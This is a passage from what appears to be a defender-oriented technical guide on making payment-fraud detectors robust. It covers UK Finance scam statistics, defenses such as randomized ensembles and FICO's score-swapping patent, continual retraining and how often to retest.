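If thieves can copy honest payments in every feature the model uses, the system flags their frauds only as often as it flags honest payments. At an FPR of 0.5%, the example detector would catch 4 out of 800 frauds. In FraudBench, freezing uneditable features protected online payments but not loan applications, which shows how much a detector's robustness depends on the features it uses.

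Features can also become easier to copy. In PYMNTS's *Fraud Is Moving Beyond Transactions to Attack Identity*, the technology chief of the payments company Paymentology says AI can now imitate voices, video and typing rhythm. Paymentology has products to sell, and the article gives no measured success rate, but a team that marked typing rhythm as uneditable a few years ago should check whether that is still true. The same executive suggests looking for behavior that repeats across many customers, since repetition may reveal that a pattern that seemed human is not.

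### When the real customer makes the payment

In an authorized push payment scam, a criminal persuades a customer to send the money, so the customer's device, password and location are all genuine. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, counted 248,070 such cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million. Cases rose 7% from the previous year, and losses rose 19%. These scams made up only 6% of fraud cases but 45% of losses. The average loss was about £2,300 per case, compared with £184 for fraud that the customer didn't authorize.

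The report separates two kinds of scam. In one, the victim means to pay a real company or person, but the criminal supplies different account details. These scams now make up under a quarter of total losses, down from more than half in 2020. Banks can check whether the name matches the account, and a warning may make the customer stop. In the other kind, victims pay the person they intend to pay, but the investment, purchase or romance turns out to be false. Losses from these scams rose 35% to £437 million, about half of it from investment scams.

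According to UK Finance, banks find this second kind hard to stop because victims trust the recipient and often ignore warnings. The scams also tend to start with small payments that look ordinary, which makes the larger ones that follow less conspicuous. The victim thus builds up a payment history that lowers the classifier's fraud score.

Lowering the threshold has limited value here. At £2,300 per missed fraud and £5 per false positive, the cost rule would justify flagging a payment with only a 0.2% chance of being a scam. But a flag leads to a warning or a phone call, and a customer who believes the scammer can insist on paying. Adversarial retraining could include payments that criminals typically ask for, but many of these payments will match genuine investments and purchases.

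The rise may not reflect the pace of new scams in 2025. UK Finance records a loss when someone confirms it, which for an investment scam can be years after the payment. A Frontier Economics report found a £73 million fall after Britain made banks reimburse most victims, and UK Finance says the results differ because they were measured differently.

### Defenses beyond the two remedies

**Adding features the attacker can't edit** gives the classifier new evidence. For a bank transfer, these might include the receiving account's age and how many strangers have recently paid it. British banks are also starting to receive real-time warning signals from mobile networks. A criminal who can't edit a feature may still be able to get a different value by using an older account or a stolen card with a suitable history. The added features may also produce more false positives among honest newcomers,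 who have no history.

**Giving less feedback** makes each trial less informative. A bank can use the same message for every refusal instead of saying that the amount was too high. But the attacker still finds out whether the payment went through, and an honest customer doesn't learn how to fix the problem. Hardt and colleagues also doubt secrecy as a defense, partly because outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that an institution that hides its classifier no longer knows what people believe about it, so it can't predict how they will respond. A team that trains against a perfectly informed attacker may then prepare for disguises that no real attacker would choose.

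**Identity checks** can fail when criminals trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, which the criminals use to approve a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. UK Finance says the checks have still reduced the average loss per case, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025 for remote purchases made with stolen card details. Over the same period, cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses barely changed.

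**Randomized ensembles** use a different random selection of models for each decision, so an attacker can't be sure that what worked once will work again. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, tested a design called RESSAP. They measured how much a support vector machine relied on each feature and how much small random changes to that feature reduced its accuracy. They used these measures to choose ten sets of features, trained one model on each with random noise added, and used a random third of the models to classify each case.

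The attacker could see only the model's decisions and searched for the smallest change to an input that would reverse them. The attack needed more queries against RESSAP than against the original model in 78.08% of cases. The paper doesn't give the average number of queries, so it's unclear how much harder the attack became. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.49%, while accuracy on unaltered data rose from 94.2% to 96.5%.

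Random selection accounted for little of the drop in attack success. Without it, the attack succeeded 35.63% of the time, about three percentage points more than with it. Without the feature selection, the attack succeeded 51.45% of the time. Random selection had a larger effect on the number of queries needed. Without it, the attack needed more queries than it did against the original model in 65.50% of cases. All the data were artificial, with 600 records, ten features and classes of equal size, so the results provide little evidence about false positives in payments. The researchers acknowledge this limit and haven't yet compared RESSAP with other robust designs.

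A thief can also exploit randomness by trying again. If a disguised payment passes 30% of the random selections, at least one of five attempts will pass 83% of the time. The bank could keep the same selection for each card, but a thief with several cards would still get several chances. Honest customers would also face some arbitrary refusals, because the same purchase might pass on one card and fail on another.

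### Showing a prober false scores

FICO, whose Falcon software scores card payments for banks, has patented a way to mislead someone who is training a surrogate. Zoldi and Liu (2021), in *Fraud Score Manipulation in Self-Defense of Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Learning*, describe swapping some of the scores below the decision threshold. With a threshold of 950, for example, the method swaps the scores of some payments between 940 and 950 with those of payments below 10. This changes neither the overall score distribution nor any decision made at the threshold, but a surrogate trained on these scores learns the wrong relationship between payments and scores.

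In FICO's test, the attacker had a surrogate model trained on a million real card transactions and submitted frauds that it expected to score between 930 and 950. Without the defense, 76% of them scored below 950 and got through. With the most swapping tested, 65% got through, and the share by value fell from 73% to 60%. The attacker had better data than most criminals could get, but the defense was still only a modest obstacle.

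This defense also works only against an attacker who can see scores. A card thief who learns only whether a payment succeeded gets the same information as before. The defense suits cases such as a dishonest employee at a company that receives the scores.

If the patented system detects an unusual volume of test queries, it also swaps scores across the threshold, which changes decisions. The false results are meant only for the prober's traffic, but the system may identify that traffic by a postal code or internet address that honest customers may also use. The patent gives no figure for the harm to them. If the example detector swapped 100 flagged payments with 100 unflagged ones, chosen at random from all its traffic, about 24 frauds would get through. The detector would also block about 100 honest customers it would otherwise have approved and approve 76 it would otherwise have blocked.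 At $200 per missed fraud and $5 per false positive, the net cost would be $4,920. The patented system sends the original scores to the bank's case-management system, so analysts could correct some of these mistakes, but a customer at a checkout may already have given up.

### Learning a new attack without forgetting the old one

Whenever a new attack appears, a team could retrain from scratch or update its hardened model. Researchers call the second approach continual robust training. It saves time, but a neural network that trains only on new examples can lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Adding trees to a boosted model can have the same effect.

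Suppose an update raises the example detector's recall on a new disguise from 25% to 60% but lowers it on the old one from 65% to 45%. If fraudsters use each disguise for 400 frauds, the updated detector catches 420 of the 800, up from 360. If they go back to using only the old disguise, it catches 360 of the 800, down from 520. A single average could hide this loss, so the team should report recall separately for each known type of attack, at the same FPR, and keep examples of every type in the training data.

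Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the original classifier unchanged and put what they learn about attacks into the separate verifier. The classifier therefore can't forget anything, although the verifier could if the team updated it carelessly. The verifier also adds a second set of false positives. Theirs rejected just over 5% of unaltered images, a rate that would stop about 50,000 honest payments a month for the example detector. With the FPR limited to 1%, it detected 22% of familiar attacks and 1% of unfamiliar attacks on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

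Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, tried to reduce the need for retraining. Their system learns how people's responses to a model have changed the data, then uses a second network to reverse the change before classification, so an existing classifier can keep working for longer. They tested it on synthetic and partly real data. In payments, the method would depend on disguised fraud keeping some trace of the original fraud, so it would not help against a perfect copy of an honest purchase.

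### How often to test again

The team should run the full search before every release of a new model, threshold or version of the feature code. How often to repeat it between releases depends on how quickly fraudsters adapt and how much a round of testing costs.

For the example detector, retraining saved $62,400 a month, or about $2,080 a day, until fraudsters found a new disguise. Suppose they find one twice a year, and the team notices and fixes it only when it next runs a test. The average delay is about 45 days with quarterly tests and 15 with monthly tests. Testing monthly would therefore prevent 60 days of losses a year, worth $124,800, or up to $15,600 for each of the eight extra tests. The true value is probably lower, because a test can miss the disguise and customers' disputes may reveal it first.

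A sensible starting point is an automated search every month and a broader exercise every quarter, in which people try methods that the software doesn't include. The monthly search should also replay old attacks, to catch forgetting. Some events justify an extra round straight away:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| Investigators confirm an evasion that the threat model had ruled out | Wider limits that include the new method |
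| The control group shows fraud shifting below the threshold | Changes similar to those in the latest missed frauds |
| Someone leaks the model, its scores or its training data | A white-box attack using whatever leaked |
| A new tool makes a disguise cheaper | The same changes at their new cost |
| The institution adds a payment method or starts accepting AI agents | Every feature that the new channel lets a customer control |

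Software may provide another trigger. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents a detector for drift caused by a model's own predictions, and lists fraud detection among the fields where this happens. Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish such changes from a holiday rush. The researchers evaluated theirs partly on three datasets to which they had added the drift themselves, so a fraud team should run a test after an alarm and wait for the result before retraining.
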